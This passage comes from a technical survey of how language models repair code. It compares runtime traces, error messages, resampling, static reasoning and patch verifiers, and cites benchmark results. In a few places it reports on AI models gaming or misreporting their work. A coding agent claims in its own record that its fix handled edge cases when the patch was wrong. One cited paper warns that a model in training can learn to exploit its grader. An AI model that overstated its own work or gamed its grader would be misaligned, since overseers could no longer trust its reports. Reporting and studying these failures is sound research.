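The log for Compress-26 is also ambiguous. The value `skipped=0` could mean that the stream had ended, that its `skip` method was broken, or that the code calling it stopped too soon. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one trace can support several explanations.

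Java's documentation helps to choose between them. According to the passage in Apache Commons' *Change TarInputStream Skip Behavior*, `skip` may skip fewer bytes than requested, "possibly 0", and the end of the stream is only one possible reason. OpenJDK's *InputStream.skipNBytes(long k) to skip exactly k bytes* proposed a separate method because `skip` doesn't guarantee the requested number. So a stream whose `skip` returns 0 may be working properly.

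The faulty method's documentation, however, said it would skip fewer bytes than requested only at the end of the stream. The user who filed Apache Commons' *COMPRESS 277* reported that the method broke this rule. They were reading an archive through a decrypting stream, whose `skip` stopped at the end of each block in memory. The two rules together mean that the method was wrong to stop the first time `skip` returned 0.

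Without those rules, a model could read the log correctly and still write a bad patch. The patch might keep calling `skip` until it returned a different value. In the current test, the stream always returns 0, so the program would never finish. Or the patch might return 10 without skipping anything. The current test would catch that too, because it checks that the next byte read is the eleventh.

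For Math-79, the outside fact, that squares can't be negative, is much simpler. But the trace makes the overflow obvious only because the total happened to wrap round to a negative number. If the coordinates had differed by 0 and 70,000, the program would have recorded 605,032,704 instead of 4,900,000,000. That is a plausible sum of squares, so a reader would have to redo the multiplication or notice that the total was too small.

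The trace doesn't show how to write the fix either. Changing only the total to `long`, Java's 64-bit integer type, wouldn't work, because the square of 48,100 is too large for an `int` and would overflow before the program added it to the total. A new trace would show the same negative number. The multiplication has to use a larger type as well.

A trace is least helpful when the model has misunderstood the task. Suppose the task is to add up the even numbers in a list, but the model writes a program that adds up the odd ones. For the numbers 1 to 5, the program returns 9 instead of 6. Its running totals are 1, 4 and 9, which are correct for adding odd numbers. Someone who goes back to the task can spot the mistake, and the trace may make it easier to see. A model that still misreads the task will find nothing wrong with those values, and may start changing code that correctly implements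 that misreading.

Adnan and Kuhn therefore expect traces to help with slips such as a wrong condition, but not with a misread task, a wrong algorithm or a missing feature. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they didn't sort the failures by cause.

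## How far does a model get by reasoning about code without running it?

For most bugs, a trace helps only when the model would otherwise misread the code, and models now misread code much less often than they used to. Reading code also takes less work than running it, because nobody has to install a project's dependencies or get its tests to work. A reader can also consider inputs that no test covers, such as the years 2000 and 2100 in the February example.

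### Predicting what a function returns

A simple way to test a model's reading is to show it a function and an input and ask what the function returns:

```python
def f(text):
    out = ""
    for c in text:
        if c not in out:
            out = c + out
    return out
```

For `f("hello")` the answer is `"oleh"`. The loop puts each new letter at the front and skips the second `l`.

*CRUXEval* (2024) introduced a benchmark of such questions, arguing that a model for code should be able to follow a few simple steps of execution. The benchmark has 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it includes only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work out mentally.

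Earlier models still got many of them wrong, scoring 46% to 81% according to *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026). By 2025, QwQ-32B scored 93%, DeepSeek-R1 95% and o3-mini 98% in *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

All three are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. That seems to be most of the explanation. When Lam and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an ordinary model, to answer directly, it got 69% right on a mix of CRUXEval functions and LeetCode solutions. When they asked it to work step by step, in effect writing its own trace, it got 92%.

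If a run takes 20 steps, a model has to get each step right about 99.9% of the time to get the final answer right 98% of the time. That is much better than the 98% per step in Adnan and Kuhn's illustration.

Comments in the code can also introduce errors into a model's own trace, but not into a recorded one, because the Python interpreter ignores them. Lam and colleagues added comments with plausible but false hints about the result. o3-mini's score fell by 11 to 13 percentage points on CRUXEval and by 20 to 28 on the LeetCode solutions, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by about two points at most. In one case, QwQ-32B worked out the right answer, kept rechecking it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

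### Finding a planted fault

Debugging is a different task from predicting output, and the best evidence that current models can also do it by reading code comes from an experiment that Daxerer and colleagues ran in October 2026.

They took 150 solved programming problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice, and planted faults in the solutions. Each fault changed one expression on one line. For example, in a program that finds the best profit from buying and selling a stock, they changed `v - mi` (today's price minus the lowest so far) to `v + mi`. Other faults shifted a number by one, altered a condition, swapped in the wrong variable, or returned a constant. They kept a fault only if it made at least one test fail, which left 610 faults in 144 programs.

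A model might do well because it remembers the published solution, so the researchers also rewrote each faulty program in five ways that changed its appearance but not its behaviour. One renamed the variables, and another added dead code and useless comments. A third restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives, so that `x > 0` might become `not (not (x > 0))`. They kept a rewritten program only if it failed the same test assertion as before and restoring the original expression fixed it, which left 3,022 rewritten programs.

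OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, then looked for the faults. Each model was tested under three conditions: without tools, with the option to run scripts and use a debugger, and with instructions to use those tools. With two runs per program and condition, there were 65,376 runs in total.

| Model | Programs | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools |
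|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Luna 6 | rewritten | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | original | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | rewritten | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | original | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Sol 6.1 | rewritten | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The models found nearly every fault from the problem description and the code alone, without seeing a failing test or an error message. Daxerer and colleagues checked a sample of 195 successful answers and found that the model's explanation identified the planted fault in 192 of them, so the models weren't just guessing the line.

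On the rewritten programs, encouraging the models to use tools removed 63% of Luna 6's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. In absolute terms the gain was small for Luna 6, which missed about 12 faults in every 1,000 instead of 33. The tools did not help Sol 6.1, which had almost no errors left to remove. Using them multiplied token use by 14.7 to 27, running time by 5.3 to 7.7, and cost by 3.4 to 5. Sol 6.1 without tools was more accurate and faster than either of the other models with them.

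Some of the gain may have come without running code. When tools were optional, Luna 6 improved by 1.5 points on the rewritten programs, even though it used no tool in 88% of its runs. Those runs accounted for 0.7 of the 1.5 points. Daxerer and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this split, because the models chose when to use the tools. Still, both Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 kept most or all of the benefit when tools were optional, almost entirely without opening the debugger.

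Double negatives made the models less accurate, while renaming variables or making programs five times as long with dead code hardly affected accuracy. In the two recipes that used double negatives, about 70% of the new errors by Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 came from picking a condition with a double negative as the bug, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The models had been told that the program contained one planted bug, and an odd-looking condition is an obvious candidate. Running the program shows that the condition works, so runtime evidence is clearly useful for ruling out code that looks wrong but is correct.

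### From short programs to real projects

These conditions are very favourable for a model that only reads the code. The median program was 8 lines long for easy problems, 11 for medium and 19 for hard. Each came with a precise description of what it should do, and the models were told that exactly one line was wrong. LeetCode problems are also public, so a model may have memorised a correct solution and compared the code with it. Rewriting the code doesn't prevent this, because the problem description stays the same.

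Finding a fault is also easier than fixing it. Daxerer earlier tested repair on 16 LeetCode programs with deliberately obscured code. Optional runtime tools again helped the weaker model much more, raising the share of bugs fixed from 78.0% to 94.8% for Qwen 3.6 but only from 91.3% to 91.7% for GPT-5.4.

Models do far worse when they have to find faults in real projects by reading the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the failing test and the source code for 90 Defects4J bugs, but no error message. At best, its first guess overlapped at least one faulty region for 59% of the bugs, and its first five guesses together covered every faulty region for only 48%. Program size doesn't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.5 is an older model than Sol 6.1 and some of these bugs need changes in several places. But some of the failures come from size.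 In one bug, the test calls `CSVParser.parse()`, while the fault is in `CSVFormat.withHeader()`, a method in a configuration class that the model kept overlooking. A log of method calls would have shown the model that method if the test ran it.

### Making the model show its evidence

Ugare and Chandra focused mainly on a different task, which is closer to the question of trust. They gave a model two patches for the same bug and asked it whether the project's tests would give the same results for both. The model could search and read the whole project, but it couldn't run the project's code.

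Left to itself, a model tends to assume what a function does from its name. Ugare and Chandra therefore made it fill in a template, which they call a certificate. The model has to:

1. state what each patch changes and what the tests check;
2. trace each relevant test through the code with each patch, and say whether it will pass;
3. name a test that gives different results, or explain why there isn't one;
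4. draw a conclusion from those claims.

They call this semi-formal reasoning, because the steps are fixed but the content is ordinary English that no program can check.

Their main example comes from Django, a Python web framework. The bug is in code that prints a year as two digits, which went wrong for years before 1000. Two agents proposed these fixes:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
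return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # patch 2
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` would give `"0476"`, whose last two characters are `"76"`. Patch 2 also gives `"76"`. Without the template, the model concluded that the patches were equivalent.

With the template, the model had to look up the function that patch 1 calls. The file defines its own `format` on line 340, and Python uses a definition in the same file before a built-in one. That version expects a date, so it crashes when it tries to read a day from the number 476. Patch 1 therefore fails the test, and patch 2 passes. The model's reading of the code is impressive, although running the test once would have shown the same result.

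Ugare and Chandra tried the method on 170 pairs of patches that they had chosen to be difficult. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, and the model took 28 steps on average instead of 10. Their percentages fit a set of 70 pairs with different test results and 100 pairs with the same results, which gives these numbers of errors:

| Type of error | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
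| Missed a real difference (of 70 pairs) | 15 | 12 |
| Saw a difference that wasn't there (of 100 pairs) | 22 | 7 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The template did much less to stop the model from judging a failing patch equivalent to a working one, which is the more serious mistake when deciding whether to accept a patch.

They then tested the template on 200 patches written by a coding agent, half of which passed the project's tests. The model compared each patch with the developer's own fix. Opus 4.5 reached 93.0% accuracy with the template and 87.0% without it. A single call to the model, which couldn't explore the project, reached 86.0%, so exploring added little until the template made the model follow the code.

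Ugare and Chandra found three main kinds of error in what was left:

- The model assumed how a function behaved and didn't trace it fully, despite the instructions.
- It guessed what an outside library did from the names of its functions, because the library's source code wasn't available.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it wouldn't affect the tests.

Running the tests would settle all three. A template can also make a wrong answer look better supported. In a separate set of questions about code, Ugare and Chandra asked a model whether a check for a missing build directory was necessary. The model traced five functions, found a case in which the directory could be empty, and confidently answered yes. It had missed code elsewhere that already handled that case.

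### What the 93% measures

The verifier in this experiment saw the developer's fix and the new tests that came with it. A repair system normally has neither, because a developer with a new bug has no known answer to compare a patch with. Checking against a known answer is useful for training models, which is what Ugare and Chandra had in mind, since it avoids setting up and running thousands of projects.

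"Equivalent" also meant only that the two patches had the same test results, so the measure misses any difference the tests don't catch. Suppose the developer had fixed the February function with patch C, the full calendar rule. Patches A and B pass the same three tests, so they would count as equivalent to patch C, and even a perfect verifier would accept them.

The chance that an accepted patch is good also depends on the share of good patches among those checked. Half of the 200 patches were good, but a weak repair system might produce only one good patch in five. If a verifier misjudged 7% of good patches and 7% of bad ones, then out of 1,000 patches from that system it would accept 186 of the 200 good ones and 56 of the 800 bad ones. Only 77% of the patches it accepted would be good.

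### Choosing among several patches

Other verifiers work without the developer's fix. In most of these experiments, an agent makes many attempts at the same bug and the verifier picks one. The researchers then check whether the chosen patch passes the benchmark's hidden tests. This allows a direct comparison between a model that reads patches and a system that writes and runs its own tests.

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) scored patches against a checklist without running them. A model first explores the project and lists what a good fix should do, giving each item a weight from 1 to 3. A second model then reads each patch and marks each item as met or not. The score is the weighted share of items met, so a patch that meets items with weights 3 and 2 but misses one with weight 1 scores 5/6.

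They tried this on 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task by Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small open-weight model. Picking a patch at random solved 39.6% of the tasks, and always picking a passing patch when there was one would have solved 65.6%. Picking with the checklist solved 54.2%. Picking with tests written by the same model that wrote the checklists solved 49.0% and cost about 52 cents per task, compared with 29 cents for the checklists.

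Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to score an agent's attempts at a task. It reads the full record of an attempt and predicts "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the score. Using it to choose among 32 attempts per task by Qwen3-Coder-Max raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% for a single attempt to 74.6%. The better of two systems that used generated tests reached only 67.6%.

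A good model that reads code without running it can therefore outperform generated tests. This supports static reasoning, but generated tests are a weak baseline, because a model that has misunderstood the bug report will write tests for the wrong behaviour. Shum and colleagues also still needed execution to build their code-reading model, since they labelled its training examples by running tests.

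### Do readers and tests make different mistakes?

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this most closely in *R2E-Gym*. They generated 26 attempts per task and compared a trained reader with a system that wrote and ran tests. The reader scored 42.8%, the tests 43.7%, and the two together 51.0%.

The tests were ineffective mostly because they didn't distinguish right patches from wrong ones. For most tasks, fewer than one in five tests gave different results for the top-ranked right and wrong patches. Many didn't reproduce the bug, or were faulty and failed even on the right fix. A few were harmful because they passed wrong patches and failed right ones. For a small number of tasks, these made up as much as 10% of the tests.

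The reader had a different weakness: it relied on the coding agent's claims about its own work. It approved one wrong patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, after giving most weight to passages in which the agent said that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked. But when Jain and colleagues trained a reader on the final patches alone, its score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%.

That drop also shows that the better reader wasn't working from source code alone. It ran nothing itself, but the record of an attempt includes the output of the agent's commands, so it could see some results of running the program, mixed in with the agent's opinions about them. Raghavendra and colleagues showed their grader only the final patch, so their result is better evidence of what a model can do just by reading code.

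Jain and colleagues combined the two methods by first having the reader make a shortlist. Each patch on it then gets one point for every generated test it passes, plus the reader's score, which lies between 0 and 1. The reader's score therefore only decides between patches that pass the same number of tests. The shortlist protects against tests that favour wrong patches, because the reader may already have excluded those patches.

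| Verifier | One attempt or random pick | Generated tests | Reader | Both | Best possible pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 26 attempts | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 16 attempts | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | better than either | 65.6% |
| Shum and colleagues, 32 attempts | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | not tested | not given |

The rows use different models and attempts, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The combined scores suggest that readers and tests catch different errors. Part of the gain may just come from breaking ties, since test scores are whole numbers and many patches get the same one. But the two kinds of failure that Jain and colleagues describe are different enough that I would expect some real gain from combining readers and tests. Shum and colleagues found a similar gain in training, where a model that learned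 from both kinds of feedback solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for one that learned from tests alone.

A reader can also object to patches that pass good, human-written tests. One bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashes the program when it saves certain figures, because some code expects a drawing object that isn't there. A patch from Qwen3-32B returned a box of size zero whenever the object was missing. It passed every hidden test but scored badly on the checklist. Like adding a null check where a program crashes, this is the sort of fix a verifier should question.

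Such objections are often wrong, though. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the cases in which a patch passed the hidden tests but got a low score. It judged 54% of the objections useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% unhelpful, for example because the checklist required one particular fix. The main scores count every patch that passes the hidden tests as a success, so they give no credit for the useful objections. Models that read patches without running them may therefore be somewhat better at finding overfitting patches than these scores suggest.

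A model can judge code without running it, but only somewhat reliably. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged whether new tests would block known wrong patches, and only about half of its positive verdicts proved correct when the researchers ran the tests. Picking among patches also gets harder as the patches get better. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model chose among three attempts by stronger agents at each SWE-bench Verified task. The attempts solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and the model's choices solved 78.2%. Perfect choices would have solved 84.4%, so the model achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that a model in training can learn to exploit the model that grades it.

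### Proofs

Proof is another way to reason about code without running it, and it can cover every input, while a single run covers only one. For the February function, someone would first write the calendar rule as a formal specification. A proof checker could then confirm that patch C meets that specification for every year, but no one could prove this for patch A or B.

In March 2026, Ugare and Chandra considered formal verification impractical for ordinary projects, because someone would have to formally specify the behaviour of whole languages and frameworks. By September, *SWE-Proof* (2026) had provided formal specifications, implementations and machine-checked proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which makes the objection much weaker.

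A proof doesn't show that the specification is right. If someone wrote a specification in which no century year is a leap year, patch B would have a valid proof. SWE-Proof used language models as auditors alongside the mechanical checks, so trust in the result still depends partly on a model's reading.

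## Does a trace in the prompt produce more fixes than an error message or another try?

When a patch fails, a repair system can send the model the error message, add a trace of the failing run, or drop the patch and ask for a new one (resampling). In experiments that change only what the model sees, traces have brought small and uneven gains. Gains were clearest on ordinary Python tasks where the model could see the failing test. On programming-contest problems, resampling did at least as well as adding a trace.

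### Early gains

In *TraceFixer*, Bouzenia, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, CodeT5, to fix one-line Python bugs. One version received only the code, while a second also received up to three steps of the trace and the "desired state", meaning the values the variables should have had where the run first went wrong. With one guess per bug, the second version fixed 63% of the bugs planted in one set of programs, compared with 50% for the first. On 20 real bugs, with ten guesses each, the second version fixed 10 and the first fixed 6.

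The desired state gives a lot away. One of the real bugs was in this line:

```python
ports = [start_port + p for p in range(5)]
```

The trace shows five port numbers, 88 to 92, and the desired state has only four, 88 to 91. A model given both has enough information to change `range(5)` to `range(4)`. But a developer has to supply the desired state, and some of TraceFixer's gain must have come from that extra information.

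In *NExT*, Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) wrote the recorded values into the code as comments, the format Adnan and Kuhn later used. They gave six models the same repair prompts with and without these comments, and asked them to reason in words before fixing the bug. The trace helped in 10 of 12 comparisons, with average gains of 4.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.3 on the other. However, the trace also included what the program returned and any exception it raised, and the prompt without a trace seems to have contained neither, so an ordinary error message might have produced much of the gain.

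*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) describes LDB, a system that divides a program's run into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branch in the middle. LDB shows the model the variables before and after each block and asks whether the block is correct. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, LDB raised GPT-3.5's score from 73.8% to 82.9%. But GPT-3.5 reached 81.1% when it only explained its own code line by line, without recorded values, so the values added about 1.8 points, or three problems. The 73.8% also came from a single attempt per problem, while GPT-3.5 with LDB could revise its program up to ten times.

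### Why another try is the right comparison

A language model often gives a different answer when asked again. Suppose it has a 10% chance of fixing a certain bug on each independent try. Six tries then have a 47% chance of fixing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁶). A loop that makes six attempts could therefore fix many more bugs than a single attempt even if its feedback were useless. We can conclude that the feedback helps only if the loop fixes more bugs than the same number of fresh tries or, better still, than fresh tries that use the same amount of compute.

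*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared ordinary repair loops with fresh tries, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Repair didn't always do better, especially on small budgets, and it was hard to predict when it would. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and also found that the results varied by model.

LDB's headline gain is not measured against repeated sampling, though the paper does plot that comparison for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. Repeated sampling levelled off after two or three rounds while LDB kept improving, which is some evidence that the recorded values helped. But each LDB round takes two calls to the model, one to judge the blocks and one to rewrite the program, while a fresh try takes only one. The TraceFixer and NExT comparisons are fairer because they allow the same number of guesses with and without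 the trace, but they don't show whether an extra guess would have helped more than the trace.

In *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues found that traces improved results in 98 of 112 cases on a set of faulty Python programs, by as much as 10.9 points for GPT-4o. But the versions with traces could keep revising, while the version without them made only one attempt. On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, they gave every version the same computing budget, and traces did not help in 36 of 56 cases.

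The two experiments used different tasks, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal. The LiveCodeBench result is also weaker than it looks. In 8 of the 56 cases, the model already solved every problem without traces, so traces could not help. The spacing of the published scores suggests a test set of only 26 problems, in which each problem would count for almost four points. Traces helped in most cases for three small models with no special training in reasoning, but in only about a fifth of cases for the larger models and reasoning models.

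### Adding a trace to the error message

Haque and colleagues tested more directly what a trace adds to an error message. Every prompt contained the faulty program, a failing test and its error message. Some prompts added nothing else, some added a recorded trace, and some instead asked the model to work through the run on its own. They wrote a separate prompt for each failing test and counted a program as fixed if at least one of the resulting patches passed all the program's tests.

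| Model | Programs | Error message only | With a real trace | With an imagined trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 138 student programs (Refactory) | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 157 Java programs (HumanEval-Java) | 85 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 456 contest programs (RunBugRun) | 221 | 216 | 132 |
| GPT-4 | 138 student programs (Refactory) | 122 | 113 | 117 |
| GPT-4 | 157 Java programs (HumanEval-Java) | 104 | 112 | 105 |
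| GPT-4 | 456 contest programs (RunBugRun) | 264 | 266 | 287 |

Haque and colleagues count two of the six comparisons as wins for the real trace, both with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also fixed one more Java program with the trace, but fewer of its patches passed (212 instead of 241). Across all three sets of programs, GPT-4 fixed 490 of 751 with the error message alone and 491 with the trace.

In the last result in the table, GPT-4 fixed more RunBugRun programs with a trace it had predicted itself (62.9%) than with the real one (58.3%). The predicted traces are unlikely to have been more accurate. When Haque and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict traces for other programs, it got only 26% exactly right for failing student programs and 15% for a more varied set.

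More likely, the instruction to trace the program made GPT-4 work step by step before it wrote a fix. Arimbur found a similar effect without traces. Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.5 points more from repair when asked to reason step by step than when given a minimal prompt. The instruction seems to help only fairly capable models, since GPT-3.5 did much worse with it on all three sets. Giving GPT-4 both the real trace and the instruction would have shown whether the recorded values added anything to the reasoning.

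### Long traces and crowded prompts

On the Java and contest programs, failed fixes tended to come from prompts with longer traces and more changes to variables, but on the student programs, the failed fixes had shorter traces. The Java and contest results don't show that long traces cause failures, because harder programs may run for longer. Haque and colleagues tried switching to another kind of prompt whenever a trace passed a certain length, but it made little difference.

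Having GPT-4 summarize the trace first worked more consistently. In four of the six comparisons, a larger share of patches passed with these summaries than with the error message alone. But GPT-4 also wrote the summaries for GPT-3.5, so the weaker model had help from a stronger one. A model that decides which values matter for a repair has also done part of the diagnosis. The summary takes an extra call, and Haque and colleagues didn't compare it with using that call for another try.

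Parasaram, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Fact Selection Problem in LLM-Based Program Repair*, found that putting too much information in a prompt can reduce the number of fixes in real projects too. They built more than 19,000 prompts for 314 Python bugs, using different combinations of seven kinds of information, including the failing test, the error message, the runtime values and the bug report on GitHub. Runtime values raised the average chance of a passing patch, and prompts that included them fixed some bugs that no other prompt did. But on 157 of the bugs, prompts with all seven kinds of information fixed 12 fewer than the best combination did.

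One of the bugs was in pandas, a data analysis library. A function that reads JSON files used the computer's default text encoding instead of UTF-8. With nearly everything in the prompt, GPT-3.5 produced 4 passing patches in 15 tries, and 2 of them were correct. With just the function, the runtime values and the GitHub issue, it produced 12 passing patches, of which 11 were correct. But it did about as well without the runtime values, because the explanation it needed was in the issue.

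A trace has a clearer advantage when the error message can't be trusted. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models write their own tests. If a test has the wrong expected answer, a correct program fails it, and the model may then change code that was right. They avoided this by showing the model the program's intermediate values without saying whether the test had passed, and they report promising improvements on both basic and contest problems. The values are accurate even when the expected answer is wrong, although a badly chosen test input may still fail to trigger the bug.

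### Training on traces

A model that has rarely seen traces might use them badly, and training could fix that. Ni and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L, a Google model, thousands of faulty programs with their traces and had it explain and fix the bugs. They then trained it on the explanations that had led to passing fixes, and its success rate rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. The same procedure without traces produced a rate of 44.1%, so most of the improvement came from practice at explaining and fixing bugs, and about five points came from the traces.

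Wang and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from traces. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of faulty and corrected programs, either without traces or with traces in one of five formats. On 378 repair tasks, only 4 of the 15 combinations of model and format beat training without traces, while two tied and nine did worse. With its best format, Llama 3.1 repaired one more program than it did without traces, and DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma 2 each repaired five more. Gains this small could be luck, because each is the best result from five formats.

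### Bugs that a repair loop couldn't fix

Adnan and Kuhn compared traces with fresh tries on tasks that an ordinary repair loop had failed to solve, where a trace seems most likely to be worth adding. They used four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first wrote a program and then had up to five chances to repair it from error messages. They kept the tasks that still ended in an assertion failure after all six attempts.

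They then retried these tasks in three ways. The first asked for six new programs with no feedback. The second restarted the repair loop with a new program and up to five repairs, this time adding a trace of the first failing test whenever an assertion failed. The third showed traces of every visible failing test.

| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks, all models | Six fresh tries | One trace | All traces |
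|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.7%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for one trace on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that call many different libraries. The figures here come from the paper's results table, where the counts for the four models add up to 299.

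On BigCodeBench, all four models solved more tasks with one trace than with fresh tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although Adnan and Kuhn ran each version only once. The model wrote the first program in each restarted loop before seeing any trace, so the trace didn't help with the 9.5% of tasks, or about 96, that those programs solved. The later repairs solved about 200 more, while the last five fresh tries would have solved roughly 130.

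One fresh try solved 9.4% of the BigCodeBench tasks on average. If every task had that same chance on every try, six tries would have solved 45% of them, but they solved only half that many. Evidently some tasks were easy to solve with another try, while the model kept failing on others.

Adnan and Kuhn didn't test restarting the loop with error messages alone. The original loop scores zero on these tasks because they selected the tasks it had failed, so its score can't be used to predict how a second run would do. A new starting program followed by five ordinary repairs might also have beaten six fresh tries. The results are good evidence that restarting with traces beats resampling on BigCodeBench, but they don't show how much of the lead came from the traces.

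The traces seem to have changed how the models repaired code. In the original loop, 28% of the BigCodeBench repairs were identical to the program that had just failed, compared with 8% when the model was given one trace. On HumanEval, this share fell from 23% to 6%. The share of attempts that passed more tests than the previous attempt rose from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench and from 12% to 24% on HumanEval. The selection of tasks probably exaggerates these changes, because a loop that keeps returning the same code is likely to fail and therefore to be included in the sample.

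### Why contest problems were different

LiveCodeBench has hidden tests, and showing the model a trace of a hidden test would reveal that test. In more than a quarter of the unsolved tasks, the original loop had produced a program that passed all the public tests and failed only hidden ones.

But hidden tests are only part of the explanation. Adnan and Kuhn also counted how many tasks passed on the public tests alone, for which the model could see the input, the expected answer and the trace. The share was 27.8% with the error-message loop and 28.5% with the one-trace loop. For the largest model, it fell from 38.4% with error messages to 29.3% with one trace.

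This fits Adnan and Kuhn's view that traces don't help with a wrong algorithm or a misread task, which they think are the more common causes of failure on contest problems. But fresh tries beat traces only 29 to 22 on the full LiveCodeBench tasks, a gap that could be chance.

### When a longer prompt pays for itself

Six calls with a trace use more tokens than six fresh tries. A fresh try needs only the task description, while a repair prompt also contains the failed program, the error message and the trace. Adnan and Kuhn gave both methods the same number of calls, but not the same number of tokens. With equal token budgets, resampling would have had more than six tries, and the gap between resampling and tracing on BigCodeBench might have been smaller.

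They give a simple rule for deciding when a trace saves tokens compared with an ordinary repair loop. The total cost is the number of calls multiplied by the tokens per call. Suppose a trace makes each call ρ times as long but reduces the number of calls by a fraction c. The new cost is (1 − c) × ρ times the old one, so the trace saves tokens only if:

c > 1 − 1/ρ

A trace that makes each call 25% longer, for example, has to save more than 20% of the calls.

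| Benchmark and feedback | Length of each call (ρ) | Calls it had to save | Calls it saved | Change in total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, one trace | 1.15 | 13% | 16% | −3.9% |
| HumanEval, one trace | 1.21 | 17% | 30% | −16.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, one trace | 1.21 | 17% | 3% | +16.7% |
| BigCodeBench, all traces | 1.50 | 33% | 15% | +28.2% |

The rule is sound, but the measured savings overstate the benefit of traces. Tasks were included only if the original loop had used all six calls on them, so any rerun that solved even a few would have saved calls, with or without a trace.

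Showing every trace cost more than showing one and repaired fewer tasks on all three benchmarks. The extra traces may have been mostly repetition or may have distracted the models. The models mentioned traces less often in their replies when they were given several. A repair system could reasonably start with one trace and add another only if the first doesn't help.

### Old models and small models

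None of these experiments tested traces on a leading model of 2026. Haque and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Wang and colleagues mostly used small models, and the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024. It is also unclear whether stronger models benefit more or less from traces. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment on BigCodeBench, one trace beat fresh tries by 2.8 points with the smallest model and by 11.2 with the largest. They suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it gets new information. But Wang and colleagues saw most of their gains with weaker models.

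A stronger model may leave fewer bugs for a trace to help with, but another try may also be less likely to fix the ones that remain. In Arimbur's tests on 257 basic Python problems, error messages alone quickly left few bugs for a trace to help fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8% of the problems at first, 86.8% after one error message and 93.8% after four.

Assertion failures were the hardest to repair in that study too. The seven models fixed about 45% of them, compared with about 77% of errors caused by undefined names. Traces could still help with some of the remaining failures, but to measure how much they help current models, someone would have to compare them with both error messages and fresh tries, using the same number of tokens for each.

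## How can recorded values be used to reject or revise a candidate fix?

In most of those experiments, the model could read the trace and then ignore it. Wu and colleagues argue for something stricter. They want runtime evidence to act as "objective constraints that candidate patches must satisfy". That could mean any of three rules:

- The explanation behind a patch must fit the recorded failure.
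- Runs that were right before the patch must stay the same after it.
- A variable must take a required value, or have a required property, at a certain point in the run.

All three compare a patch with recorded values, so they are easy to confuse, but they reject different patches.

### Fitting the recorded failure

In Compress-26, the log showed that the program never reached the subtraction, which ruled it out as the cause. A simple program could run the same check without understanding the code. If a patch changes only lines that the failing test never reaches, the test will normally run as before and fail again. The older Java repair system Nopol (Xuan, Martinez and colleagues, *Nopol*, 2018) looks for places to patch only among the statements that a failing test executed.

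In the February example, the log for 1900 shows that `year % 4` came to 0 and that the function returned 29. This rules out a patch that changes only the line `return 28`, because that line never ran. It doesn't rule out A, B or C, which are all based on the explanation that the condition wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The log fits that explanation. The three patches give different results for other century years, which the log doesn't cover.

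The rule is also weak against any patch that makes the failing test pass, because such a patch must have changed something the test runs.

### Keeping what already worked

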